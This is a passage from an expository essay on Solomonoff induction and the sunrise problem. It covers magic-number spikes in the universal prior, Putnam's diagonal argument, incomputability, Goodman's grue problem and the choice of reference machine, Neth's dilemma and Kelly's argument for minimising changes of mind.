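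The guarantee is weaker if only part of the record follows a rule. For example, every second symbol might repeat the symbol before it, while the others follow no pattern. According to Bauwens and Kuznetsov, earlier work by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the error on the predictable symbols still goes to zero. But Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that, for some rules, there is no limit on the sum of these errors. There is a limit on the sum of their squares, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the program for the rule. A learner that records sunrises among many unpredictable events may therefore take much longer to learn the pattern of sunrises than the simple bound suggests.

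### The chance of a break after n ones

The universal prior favours "always" over "until day n", unlike the Bayesian Occam factor. A program that prints n ones and then a zero has to specify n, which takes K(n) bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the rest of the instructions, while a program that prints ones for ever doesn't need to specify n. The prior for "until day n" is therefore smaller by a factor of about 2^K(n). Sunrises up to day n don't change this ratio, so it still holds when the learner predicts whether the sun will rise the next day.

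Hutter proves that this penalty determines the forecast:

M(0 after n ones) = 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor

"Up to a constant factor" means that the ratio of the two sides stays between two fixed positive numbers, whatever n is.

The chance of a break cannot be much smaller than this, because any program that prints at least n ones can be modified to break the run after day n. An instruction added at the front runs the original program until it has printed n symbols, then prints a zero and stops. This instruction takes K(n) bits plus a constant, so the modified program's weight is smaller than the original's by a factor of 2^(K(n) + constant). Adding up the weights of the modified programs gives the lower limit.

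The upper limit depends on the run breaking only once. The records "one 1, then 0", "two 1s, then 0" and so on exclude one another, so M's probabilities for them add up to at most 1. A program can also approximate these probabilities from below. We can use any list of probabilities with both properties to build a code that gives short descriptions to the probable numbers. K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n, so the nth probability cannot exceed 2^(−K(n)) by more than a constant factor. The forecast is this probability divided by M's probability for the run. The division changes it by at most another constant factor, because the probability of the run never falls below the weight of "always".

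### Magic numbers

M's prediction after n ones therefore depends on K(n), the complexity of the number n. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, and the encoding must also mark where the number ends, so K(n) is at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, plus a constant. Most numbers have no description much shorter than their binary digits, but a few have very short ones. For example, 1,048,576 is 2^20, so a program can store the number 20 and compute the power.

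We can roughly estimate the difference by treating the upper bound as K(n) and dropping all constants. For an ordinary day near 2^20, log₂ n is about 20 and 2 log₂ log₂ n is about 8.6, for a total of 28.6 bits and a chance of a break of about 2 in a billion. For day 2^20 itself, we only need to describe the number 20, so the same formula gives 4.3 + 4.2 = 8.5 bits and a chance of about 1 in 370.

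These are not actual values of M, because the formula gives only an upper limit on K and drops constants that depend on the reference machine and could be large. If the instruction "raise 2 to this power" took ten bits, for example, the chance on day 2^20 would be about 1 in 380,000. But the gap between powers of two and their ordinary neighbours grows without limit, so for large enough powers it exceeds any fixed constant. Hutter calls days with such simple numbers magic numbers, and says that M "fears doom" more on day 2^20 than on a comparable random day.

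The table compares these figures with the previous section's two frequency models, in which the chance of a break is about 1/n under Laplace's rule, or about 1/n² when half the prior is on "always".

| Learner | Ordinary day near 2^20 | Day 2^20 | After Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 1.83 million |
| Half the prior on "always" | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 3.3 trillion |
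| Universal prior, constants dropped | 1 in 420 million | 1 in 370 | 1 in 790 million |

The last figure assumes that 1,826,213 is an ordinary number. But it is the number of days in 5,000 years, so a machine with the length of the year built in could describe it more briefly and would give a break a higher probability.

On ordinary days, the universal prior M gives a forecast between those of the two frequency models. It cannot stay as confident as the learner with the lump, because the upper limit on K(n) keeps the chance of a break above 1/(n × (log₂ n)²), up to a constant factor, and for large n this is far more than 1/n². For most n, 2^(−K(n)) is below 1/n, so M is usually at least as confident as Laplace's rule, again up to a constant factor.

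M's predictions are much less certain for the distant future. The number 2^(2^20) has more than 300,000 digits, but a program for it also needs little more than the number 20. With constants dropped, "until day 2^(2^20)" therefore gets the same 1 in 370, and a million sunrises don't refute it. There are always fairly simple numbers further out, so the probability that the run will break some day falls towards zero more slowly than any rate that a program could compute. With the lump, it falls roughly as 1/n. The probability of "always" can thus approach 1 for two learners at very different speeds.

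Hutter admits that the spikes look odd and may encourage prophets of doom, but he considers them "not completely absurd". Things do sometimes happen at special numbers. Engineers expected major software failures on 1 January 2000. Cell counts in early embryos follow the powers of two, and petal counts in some flowers follow the Fibonacci numbers. Simple numbers also appear more often on web pages than complex ones. He adds that M cannot spike too high too often, because the chances of a break, added up over every day of an endless run, have a finite total. He interprets M as a reason to be more prepared on such days without expecting anything unusual.

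His last defence is that we often do not know when a sequence began. Nobody knows exactly how many times the sun has risen, so a forecaster would have to average over many possible values of n. If a million counts are equally likely and 2^20 is one of them, the spike adds only about 3 in a billion to the chance of a break tomorrow, which is similar to the chance on an ordinary day.

This last reply works for astronomers but not for a learner that has counted from its first observation, as Solomonoff's learner does. The examples are also weaker than they look, because in both cases people knew of a mechanism that made the number special. Engineers worried about the year 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and cell counts follow the powers of two because each cell divides into two. M gives extra probability to a break in the pattern on day 2^20 of any run,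 even without such a mechanism. Still, the spikes follow from the definition, so a prediction that Solomonoff's learner will expect "always" a little more each day will be wrong on some days.

### Why no program can learn every pattern

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computer program can learn every pattern that a program can produce, although the loss bound seems to imply that such a learner exists. Putnam was arguing against Carnap's inductive logic. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, he charged that no numerical definition of "degree of confirmation" can adequately reconstruct how people reason from experience.

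Putnam required a universal method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. These conditions conflict, because for any computable learner we can construct a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. Each day, we calculate the learner's forecast and make the next symbol 0 if the forecast gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The learner never gives the actual symbol a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit every day, forever. The sequence is computable because a program can run the learner and apply this rule.

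Laplace's rule illustrates how simple the resulting pattern can be. Before any observations, it gives 1 and 0 equal chances, so the first symbol is 1. It then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second symbol is 0. The chances are now equal again, so the third symbol is 1. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Laplace's rule never learns this alternation, because it uses only how often each symbol has occurred. Defeating a more sophisticated learner would take a more complicated sequence, but never one much more complex than the learner itself, because the program for the sequence consists of the learner's program and a few extra instructions.

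Sterkenburg's version of the argument uses runs of ones. To apply it to an ordinary computable learner, we search for a number of ones after which the learner gives another 1 more than half the probability, then write down that many ones and a 0. After this record, we search for a number of further ones that again brings the learner's probability for a 1 above half, write those down followed by another 0, and so on. Each 0 appears when the learner expects a 1, so the learner is wrong infinitely often.

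The learner could avoid this only if one of the searches never succeeded. But then, after some record, the sun could rise every day forever and the learner would never come to expect it. So every program has some computable sequence that it never learns to predict, and for a program that doesn't learn from sunrises, that sequence is even simpler.

M would eventually learn to predict all these sequences, since its total loss on each is at most the length of the program that produces it. M is therefore not computable.

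### Why M cannot be computed

M is difficult to calculate because no general method can tell what every program will eventually print. To estimate M for ten ones in a row, we can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add each program's weight to the total once it has printed ten ones. The total rises towards M's true value, but we never know how close it is. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print ten ones, and no general method can rule this out. For the same reason, we can find shorter programs for a number but cannot, in general, be sure that we have found the shortest, whose length is the number's K.

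The forecast is even harder to approximate, because it divides one of these rising totals by another. The estimate goes up when the numerator rises and down when the denominator rises. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no program can approximate the forecasts from below, although a program can approximate M that way.

Sterkenburg's runs of ones give a simpler proof of this. Suppose we could approximate M's forecast of another 1 from below. Once an estimate that can only rise passed 1/2, we would know that the true value was above 1/2. We could then carry out the construction against M and produce a computable sequence on which M is wrong infinitely often. The loss bound rules that out, so no such approximation exists. The estimates we can compute do converge on the right forecast, but a later estimate can be worse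 than an earlier one.

M also gives some probability to programs that print n ones and then nothing more, so after a run of n ones, its probabilities for a next 1 and a next 0 add up to less than 1. One can rescale these probabilities or exclude such programs. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that excluding them makes the predictions harder to compute, because for some universal machines no program's estimates converge on the resulting values.

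### An ideal to approximate

Solomonoff accepted that M cannot be computed and did not think it mattered much. He wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability, his name for the theory, could serve as "a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems". In a 2009 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he went further and claimed that its incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". A forecaster who cannot compute M might still use it to judge which practical methods come closest to the ideal.

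One can approximate M by limiting how long each program may run, or by replacing the universal machine with an ordinary file compressor. Hutter reports that researchers have applied such methods successfully to many problems. With enough time and memory, a time-limited version comes as close to M as one likes on any given record.

Sterkenburg objects that anyone using an approximation of M has to decide each day when to stop calculating and make a forecast. If a program makes that decision, the whole method is computable, so Putnam's construction defeats it and it loses the universal reliability that made M an ideal. If no program can make the decision, the method is of no practical use. He also argues that any computable method counts as an approximation of M under some choice of universal machine and set of limits. Calling a successful method an approximation of M therefore does not explain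 its success.

Part of this objection goes too far as a case against ideals in general. A method can fail on some sequence in principle and still be excellent on the sequences it is given, and Putnam's construction has to be tailored to each learner. But the defence needs a reason to think that a better approximation forecasts better within the time available. Convergence with unlimited resources is not enough, and the loss bound for M does not provide such a reason.

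Sterkenburg also doubts that Occam's razor explains much of M's success. The proof of the loss bound doesn't rely on simplicity and works for any mixture that gives each hypothesis a positive weight. A defender can reply that weights adding up to 1 must become tiny for almost all of infinitely many hypotheses, and that program length is a principled way to decide which ones get the larger weights. Hutter's result that no computable prior can improve the bound by more than a constant supports this reply, but the constant can be large enough to change the forecast of interest.

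For example, the farmer from the first section put 99% on "until day 10,000". Suppose he now divides the remaining 1% among all hypotheses as the universal prior does. M then has a weight of 1/100 in his mixture, so on any record his total log loss exceeds M's by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. He will learn every computable pattern with finite total error. Yet after 10,000 sunrises, he is at least 99% sure that the sun will not rise the next morning. Sterkenburg's equivalence between mixtures and machines implies that these beliefs are exactly the universal prior of some other reference machine.

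## The objection that simplicity depends on the language

Solomonoff's rule gives a forecast only after someone chooses a reference machine, which the rule does not specify. So even the farmer who expects darkness after day 10,000 can claim to follow the rule. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for ordinary words about ten years before Solomonoff's paper.

### Grue and bleen

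Suppose a gemmologist has examined many emeralds before some time t, and every one was green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. The gemmologist's emeralds are all both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first examined after t, which are blue if they are grue. This doesn't require any emerald to change colour, only that no blue one is examined before t.

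Carnap replied that "grue" has a date in its definition and "green" does not, and that learners should generalise only with purely qualitative words, whose definitions mention no particular time or place. Goodman answered with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so in their language "green" is the word with a date in its definition. The definitions have the same form in both languages, so no rule about the form of a definition can separate the good words from the bad ones.

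We can do the same to the sunrise. The ordinary record has a 1 for each sunrise and a 0 for each dark morning. A switched record uses this code up to day X and the reverse code from day X+1. In the switched record, a sun that always rises produces X ones followed by zeros, and a sun that rises until day X and never again produces only ones. The two records are identical up to day X, so a learner that expects more ones will then predict a sunrise from the ordinary record and darkness from the switched one.

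In 1960 the philosophers Barker and Achinstein argued that the two languages are not symmetric, because a speaker of the grue language, whom they called Mr. Grue, needs to know the date before he can tell whether an object is grue. According to *Goodman Paradox, Hume's Problem, Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, Goodman replied that they had failed to prove this, since each pair of words can be used to define the other.

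Physics does seem to support Barker and Achinstein. A meter can detect green light without a clock, but it would need one to detect grue things. However, this argument relies on what we know about light and clocks, all of which scientists learned by generalising with words like "green". It helps a learner that already knows some physics, but not one that has seen only a run of ones.

One can also use the symmetry to argue against Goodman. If no fact outside the record distinguishes the two vocabularies, they may be two notations for the same facts, and we should not expect any method to choose between them. But the two sunrise hypotheses describe different futures, because a bright morning differs from a dark one in more than its name.

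Goodman's own solution was to look at the history of the words. People have used "green" in a great many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses have the same record of success, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this describes how people in fact choose their words for induction and does not ultimately justify the choice. It also gives no forecast for a learner without a history. (Kelly's answer to Goodman counts changes of mind instead.)

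### A machine with a date built in

A programming language also has basic words, which are its built-in operations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two Python programs. One prints zeros forever and takes two lines. The other prints ten zeros and then ones forever, and takes more lines because it has to count to ten. A learner that measures length in Python will therefore predict more zeros after the tenth. But Neth points out that this depends on which operations are basic. He calls a machine "natural" if the all-zeros string has the shorter program on it, and "gruesome" if the string that switches to ones does.

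It is easy to build a gruesome machine. Let U be an ordinary universal machine on which "always" takes 10 bits. We define a new machine, V, by what it does with the first bit of its input:

- If the first bit is 1, V prints X ones and then zeros for ever.
- If the first bit is 0, V runs U on the rest of the input.

V is universal, because it can run any program for U by adding one bit to it. On V, "until day X" takes 1 bit and "always" takes 11. If we consider only these two programs, a learner that uses V favours "until day X" by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. Both hypotheses imply every sunrise up to day X, so the odds stay the same until then.

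Suppose X is 10,000 and the sun always rises. The learner gives the first 10,000 sunrises a joint probability of just over one half, so its total log loss over those days is about 1 bit. It then gives the next sunrise a probability of 1 in 1,025, which adds about 10 bits of loss. That sunrise refutes the 1-bit program. Only the programs that V passes on to U are left, and they keep their relative weights, so from then on the learner makes exactly the same forecasts as a learner that uses U.

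The total loss is 11 bits on V and 10 on U, so the loss bound for V is only 1 bit worse, whatever the value of X. Because the bound does not limit when the learner errs, the machine's designer can choose the day of the error.

V adds one special program to an otherwise ordinary machine, so it is not an exact counterpart of "grue". An exact counterpart is a machine W that runs U and flips every output symbol after the Xth. A program that prints ones forever on U ("always") prints X ones and then zeros on W ("until day X"), and a program that prints X ones and then zeros on U prints ones forever on W.

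The table compares the three machines for X = 10,000. It uses the same rough formula for K(X) as for the magic numbers, with constants dropped, which gives about 21 bits. It again includes only one program for each hypothesis.

| | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for "always" | 10 | 11 | 31 |
| Bits for "until day 10,000" | 31 | 1 | 10 |
| Odds after 10,000 sunrises | 1.8 million to 1 for "always" | 1,024 to 1 for "until day 10,000" | 1.8 million to 1 for "until day 10,000" |
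| Loss if the sun rises on day 10,001 | almost none | 10 bits | 21 bits |
| Total loss if the sun always rises | 10 bits | 11 bits | 31 bits |

All three learners give more weight to shorter programs and will eventually predict a sunrise every day. But for the morning after day 10,000, one gives sunrise a probability close to 1, while the other two give it a probability close to 0.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

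The standard reply to this objection is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines, there is a number c, which depends only on the two machines, such that for every object x:

the complexity K of x on one machine and its complexity K on the other differ by at most c bits

The proof uses a translator, a program that makes one machine behave like the other. Machine B will print x if it runs the translator for machine A followed by A's shortest program for x. The complexity of x on B is therefore at most its complexity on A plus the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction with another translator, and c is the length of the longer translator.

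The theorem has a counterpart for forecasts. Each of the two universal priors assigns every record at least 2^(−c) times the probability the other assigns, so the two learners' total log losses never differ by more than c bits.

This guarantees that the complexity per symbol on two fixed machines becomes the same as the sequence grows, as Sterkenburg notes, because a fixed number of bits divided by the length becomes negligible. In the table, V and U disagree by 31 bits about the odds between the two hypotheses, which is 0.003 bits a day over 10,000 days. But the forecast for day 10,001 depends on all 31 bits.

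The theorem starts with two machines and then gives one constant that bounds the difference between their complexities for all sequences. If we start with a particular sequence and then choose the machines, Sterkenburg points out, the difference "can be literally anything". The same is true of the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors give the sequence. A forecaster always has a particular finite record, and the theorem does not imply that two learners agree about any such record.

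Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, generalizes the point to any finite record and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it. For any order we choose, some universal language ranks those hypotheses by length in that order, because we can assign short descriptions to any finite number of sequences and still have descriptions left for all the others. No finite amount of data can therefore make one surviving hypothesis more probable than another in every language. Muhlstein concludes that all learning is relative to an initial guess and that we can measure only improvement on that guess.

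Learning is still possible despite that conclusion. Once a learner that uses V sees a sunrise on day 10,001, it cannot repeat its mistake about that date. But someone could build another machine with its date set at day 20,000, or any later day, and the observations so far would not be evidence against it.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff's theory can appeal to long-run convergence. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about learners who update on the same data. Suppose every event with a positive probability for learner A also has a positive probability for learner B. Then, with probability 1 according to A, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event goes to zero as the data accumulate.

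Universal priors meet this condition in both directions, because each gives every record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. The exception allows some sequences on which two universal priors never come to agree, but an endless run of sunrises is not one of them, since every universal prior gives it a positive probability. If the sun always rises, all learners with universal priors will end up expecting it to.

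Neth grants, for the sake of argument, that this convergence makes the theory objective in a worthwhile sense. But no program can compute a universal prior, and defenders usually respond by approximating one. Neth argues that they cannot combine this response with the appeal to convergence.

Neth's argument starts from the endless sequence that Putnam's construction produces for any computable learner. The learner must give that sequence a probability of zero, because otherwise its forecasts along the sequence would eventually rise above one half, which the construction prevents. Two computable approximations of the universal prior can each give a positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out, in which case they don't meet the condition of the convergence theorem. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018) that if learner A gives a positive probability to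 something that learner B rules out, then A must also give a positive probability to the two polarising, which means that shared data drive the largest difference between their probabilities towards 1.

Two computable learners in the sunrise example polarise in this way. As the run gets longer, the learner that gave "always" a prior probability of one half becomes almost certain of it, while the learner that uses Laplace's rule keeps the probability of "always" at zero. Both learners count as approximating some universal prior by Sterkenburg's argument about approximations.

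However, these two learners agree more and more about tomorrow, since both become almost certain of another sunrise. Polarisation can therefore be limited to the endless future, which nobody will ever observe. More seriously, learners can also disagree for ever about the next observation. Laplace's rule never learns the alternating record, while a learner that gave the alternation some prior probability becomes almost certain of each next symbol.

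The defender can either keep the uncomputable ideal, which guarantees convergence but which no person or computer can use, or use a computable approximation and lose the guarantee that the choice of machine will stop mattering. Neth adds that even if everybody agreed on the machine, they could still disagree about which approximation method to use.

Neth considers two responses. We could accept only approximations that all rule out the same sequences, which would restore convergence. But then we would have to assume in advance that certain computable patterns do not occur, and Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid such assumptions. Or we could say that our real beliefs are the uncomputable prior and that the approximation is only a tool for working them out. Neth doubts that a physical reasoner can have beliefs that no computation could represent.

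The dilemma shows that convergence is not guaranteed, but particular approximations may still converge on the data they receive. For an unbroken run, both learners only need to start with some positive probability for "always", because each will then become nearly certain of it. When this happens still depends on the choice of machine or approximation, and the uncomputable ideal is no better in this respect, as machine V shows.

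### Does simplicity do any work?

Sterkenburg's objection is more fundamental than the one about the choice of machine. He attributes the universal prior's success to dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have a positive weight. He thinks simplicity is one way of describing the prior and may add nothing to the explanation of its success.

His main evidence is a representation theorem, which shows that several different recipes produce exactly the same set of priors. Solomonoff's recipe feeds fair coin flips to a universal machine. Another recipe, defined without reference to programs, is a weighted sum of all the hypotheses whose probabilities can be computably approximated from below. The weights are positive and can follow any computable rule. With a suitable choice of machine or weights, either recipe can produce any prior that the other produces.

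The theorem also holds for sources of random input other than a fair coin. Subject to a technical condition on the machines, the source can be any computable one that gives each individual infinite sequence a probability of zero. One example is a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten. A program of ten ones then has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%, while a program of two zeros has a probability of only 1%, so the longer program is more probable. Yet if we let the machine vary, the biased coin and the fair coin produce the same set of priors. A prior that makes shorter programs more probable under one description therefore may not do so under another.

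Sterkenburg also points out that any learner's forecasts correspond to some way of measuring length. A standard result in coding theory gives a hypothesis of probability p a description of about −log₂ p bits. For the farmer who puts 99% on "until day 10,000" and 1% on "always", the first hypothesis is 0.01 bits long and the second is 6.6 bits long, so he prefers the simpler hypothesis by this measure. If we place no limits on which measures count, everyone follows Occam's razor, and the advice to follow it is empty.

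A defender can correctly reply that dominance alone gives no forecast for tomorrow, because the forecast also depends on the sizes of the weights. But those sizes come from a choice of machine that the theory does not justify, so the reply does not adequately defend the appeal to simplicity.

### Why every prior favours something "simple"

A commenter on the online essay *Against Occam's Razor* argues that probability theory alone makes a weak form of the razor inevitable. Suppose there are infinitely many hypotheses and we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with computer programs. Their prior probabilities add up to 1, so for any small amount of probability, there is a point in the list after which all the remaining hypotheses together have less than that amount. If the list runs from simple to complex, sufficiently complex hypotheses must be improbable, whatever prior the learner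 started with.

The argument is valid, and it limits how many hypotheses can have a high prior. At most 1,000 hypotheses can each have a prior probability of 0.1% or more, because the probabilities of 1,001 such hypotheses would add up to more than 1. The infinitely many others must each have a prior below 0.1%.

But as the commenter says, "complexity" can mean anything here. The argument works for every ordering of the hypotheses, including one that starts with "until day 10,000" and puts "always" in millionth place. It also doesn't show where in the list the probabilities become small. Even the learner with the even spread satisfies it, although that learner increasingly expects a break as the run goes on. Another commenter objects that people will only write down finitely many hypotheses, and that a prior over those can favour the complex ones to any degree.

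To forecast a sunrise from this argument, we would need to know which thousand hypotheses are favoured and how probable each is. A measure of simplicity was supposed to supply that information.

### The search for a natural machine

Machine V looks contrived, and defenders of the universal prior say that we should not use machines like it. Hutter's version of this reply is that natural machines have short translators between them. None of the many programming languages designed for general use has a one-word command for printing 10,000 ones and then zeros.

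The translators between U and V support this reply. V needs only 1 extra bit to imitate U, but to imitate V, U needs about 21 bits to describe the number 10,000, plus some further instructions. The arbitrary date in V makes the translator U needs longer, so we might hope to recognise gruesome machines by how hard they are to imitate.

This test can't separate U from machine W, because the translators between them have the same length. To imitate W, U needs a program that reverses the output after day X. W can imitate U with the same program, because reversing a symbol twice restores it. Whichever machine we start with, the other is the one with a date in it. This is Goodman's symmetry, expressed in program lengths. Muhlstein argues on similar grounds that no language is fundamentally simpler than another, because once we take one as the default, the others require a translator and so look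 more complex.

The physicist Markus Müller attempted a more systematic solution in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). He imagined a process in which universal machines receive random input that sometimes makes one machine imitate another. If unnatural machines are hard to imitate, this process should rarely arrive at them, and the share of time it spends at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. Nobody would have to choose a starting machine. But Müller proved that the process has no stable shares over the set of all universal machines. He took the reason for this failure as a sign that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine would fail. The method can work for some restricted sets of machines, but then someone has to choose the set.

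Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, describes the same problem informally. The constant in the invariance theorem can matter a great deal in practice because real reasoners have limited time and memory, so we would like to consider only machines that can simulate one another with little overhead. Choosing the simplest reference machine requires a measure of simplicity for machines, which is the original problem. If we use some other principle to choose, that principle is at least as important as Occam's razor.

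Another principle comes from physics. Goertzel considers calling a program simple if a physical system can represent it with little energy. A device that reverses its output after 10,000 days needs some way to count the days, so this measure would probably rank U ahead of W. Goertzel finds the approach reasonable in some contexts, but it requires us to accept a theory of physics first. If scientists arrived at that theory by preferring simple hypotheses, using it to justify the razor would be circular.

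*Against Occam's Razor* suggests measuring hours of work instead. It recommends the model that is easiest to work with and argues that the usual razor succeeds mainly because short models are often easy ones. This measure doesn't require a reference machine, but ease depends on the tools a person already has, and so on the learner's past, as Goodman's entrenchment does. In the essay's example, a complex theory becomes the better choice because mathematicians have developed powerful methods for it.

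A bad choice of machine does limited harm to a learner that only watches. The sun rises on day 10,001 whatever the learner predicts, so the learner sees its mistake and can correct it. A bad choice can do much more harm to a learner that also acts. Leike and Hutter studied this case in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), using AIXI, Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's learner to an agent that chooses actions to earn rewards. They built universal priors that make it near certain, by the agent's estimate, that any departure from some fixed course of action leads to very low reward forever. As long as that course brings a tolerable reward, the agent never departs from it and so never gets the evidence that its estimate was wrong.

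Similarly, a farmer who believes that ploughing one particular field would ruin him forever will leave it alone, and he won't learn that he is wrong from any number of harvests elsewhere. The loss bound still holds, since he predicts everything he observes very well. But it covers only the observations he makes, and his prior determines which ones he makes.

### What would settle the choice

Someone could defend the universal prior by finding a set of acceptable machines with translators so short that the forecast is the same on all of them, without singling out one machine. If any two machines in the set can imitate each other using translators of at most c bits, switching between them changes the length of each hypothesis by at most c bits, and the difference between two lengths by at most 2c. On an ordinary machine, "always" is shorter than "until day X" by about K(X) bits. So if K(X)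 is greater than 2c, "always" is shorter on every acceptable machine.

For day 10,000, K(X) is about 21 bits, so the guarantee applies only if the translators are no longer than about 10 bits. Real translators are much longer. Even if a translator took only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text, the guarantee would apply only to dates that take more than 2,000 bits to describe. Any number with fewer than 570 digits takes fewer bits than that, so even a translator this short is too long for the theorem to settle the forecast for any date of practical interest.

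In practice, ordinary programming languages probably all rank "the sun always rises" ahead of "the sun rises until day 10,000", as Python does. They agree because people designed them with similar needs and habits, not because of the invariance theorem. To use that agreement as a reason to expect a sunrise, one would have to argue that those habits fit the world. Such an argument would be about the world and how people came to have their concepts, and Sterkenburg suspects that any case for a particular machine will turn out to be a case for a particular inductive bias.

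Someone who only wants to predict what a given learner will expect needs a machine that describes that learner, even if it is not the right machine in general, and can look for it by experiment. The experimenter gives the learner other problems in which several patterns fit the data, records which continuations it prefers, and works out a measure of simplicity that accounts for those choices. The measure must then stay fixed while the learner sees the run of ones. If the experimenter adjusts it after seeing the learner's forecast, it can be made to fit any answer, because some universal machine ranks the hypotheses in the order needed to produce that answer.

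## Preferring the rule that needs the fewest changes of mind

Kelly and two other philosophers, Oliver Schulte and Konstantin Genin, defend extrapolating a run with an argument that doesn't rely on measuring program lengths or giving simple hypotheses a higher prior. They compare the methods a learner could use to answer a question and prefer those sure to reach the truth with the fewest changes of mind.

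Kelly took this approach because he thinks Bayesian accounts of the razor assume the bias they set out to explain. A Bayesian gives simple theories high priors, applies Bayes' rule and finds that simple theories are favoured. Kelly objects that the same procedure could "explain" a preference for anything, so it explains nothing. He also doubts that a fixed preference can indicate the truth, because the razor favours the simple theory however complex the truth is, just as a stuck thermometer shows the same temperature whatever the weather.

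Kelly accepts that a learner with a bias towards simplicity will still reach the truth in the long run, but if the learner had almost any other bias, its effect would also fade as data accumulate. He compares defending the simplicity bias on these grounds to claiming that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it.

He wants a kind of help that is weaker than pointing at the truth but stronger than merely not preventing us from finding it. In his example, a lost driver asks a local resident for directions. The resident sends every stranger to the same motorway entrance without knowing where any of them live. This is good advice for all of them, because a driver who ignores it will have to turn round and come back.

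### What observations can settle

Hume observed that bread had nourished him in the past, and asked whether it follows that other bread will do so in future. Genin and Kelly (2014), in *Inductive Learning and Ockham's Razor*, reduce his example to two possible worlds, one where bread always nourishes and one where it stops nourishing some day. People in the first world can never rule out that they live in the second, because bread there would also nourish them until the day it stopped. People in the second world will eventually rule out the first, when a loaf fails to nourish them.

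A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, a finite number of observations will show that it is false. It is verifiable if, whenever it is true, a finite number will show that it is true. "Always" is refutable but not verifiable, since one dark morning disproves it but no number of sunrises proves it. "The run will break some day" is the negation of "always", so it is verifiable but not refutable. "Until day X" is both, because observations through day X+1 show whether it is true.

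Genin and Kelly base their definition of simplicity on this asymmetry. Hypothesis P is simpler than hypothesis Q if, whenever P is true, no observation will ever refute Q. "Always" is therefore simpler than "the run will break some day". The definition uses only the logical relations between observations and hypotheses, so it needs no reference machine.

### At most one change of mind

Suppose that each day a learner is asked whether the sun will always rise, and says "always", says "it will break" or gives no opinion. It changes its mind when it drops an answer for the other one or for no opinion. A learner is reliable if, on every possible record, it eventually gives the correct answer and keeps it. A sceptic who says only what the record proves is not reliable, because if the sun always rises, he will never give an answer.

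1. Consider a learner that says "always" until the sun fails to rise. If the run never breaks, it never changes its mind. If the run breaks, it changes its mind once, and nothing can overturn its new answer. It is therefore reliable and changes its mind at most once.
2. No reliable learner can guarantee fewer changes. If the sun keeps rising, a reliable learner must say "always" by some day k. The sun could still fail to rise on day k+1, and the learner would then have to change its answer.
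3. Now consider a reliable learner that says "it will break" during the run. If the sun keeps rising, it must eventually switch to "always", or it could be wrong for ever. The sun could then fail to rise the next morning and force it to switch back, which makes two changes.
4. A reliable learner with the best possible guarantee therefore never bets on a break while the run continues.

This still allows a learner to withhold its opinion for as long as it likes, provided that it eventually says "always". Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, rules out such delay by also requiring speed. A learner that waits until day 100 to say "always" never reaches the truth sooner than one that says it from the start, and reaches it later if the sun always rises. Schulte proves that only one reliable method both minimizes changes of mind in the worst case and has no rival that is sometimes faster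 and never slower. For the sunrise, that method is to say "always" until the sun fails to rise. His example is a physicist looking for a new particle, who should say that it does not exist until an experiment detects it.

The sun might also fail to rise and then come back. Kelly covers this kind of case with a machine that emits an unknown but finite number of particles, which the learner has to count. We can count dark mornings the same way. A learner that always gives the number seen so far changes its mind once per dark morning. Suppose another learner has seen two dark mornings and guesses that there will be three in total. If the sun keeps rising, this learner must eventually go back to two, and a third dark morning would then force it to return to three.

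The number of dark mornings has no limit, so neither learner has a finite worst case. Kelly therefore compares them from the guess onwards. From then on, observations can force the second learner to make every change the first would make, plus an extra one at the start.

Some philosophers object that changes of mind are a practical nuisance unrelated to knowledge. Kelly answers that scientists are right to frown on retracted papers, because a retraction is a visible sign that something went wrong. However, some changes seem worse than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), Genin and Kelly have studied a weaker requirement that counts only changes from a true answer to a false one. The argument for "always" still holds under this requirement if the question is whether the run will ever break, since a learner that correctly says "it will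 break" may have to switch to the false answer "always" and then back.

But the argument fails if the learner has to name the day of the break. A learner could then predict a break tomorrow, be wrong, predict one for the day after, and continue for years before settling on "always". If the sun always rises, each of those changes replaces one false answer with another, so none of them counts. To rule out this behaviour, we have to count changes from one false answer to another as well.

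### Schulte's answer to Goodman

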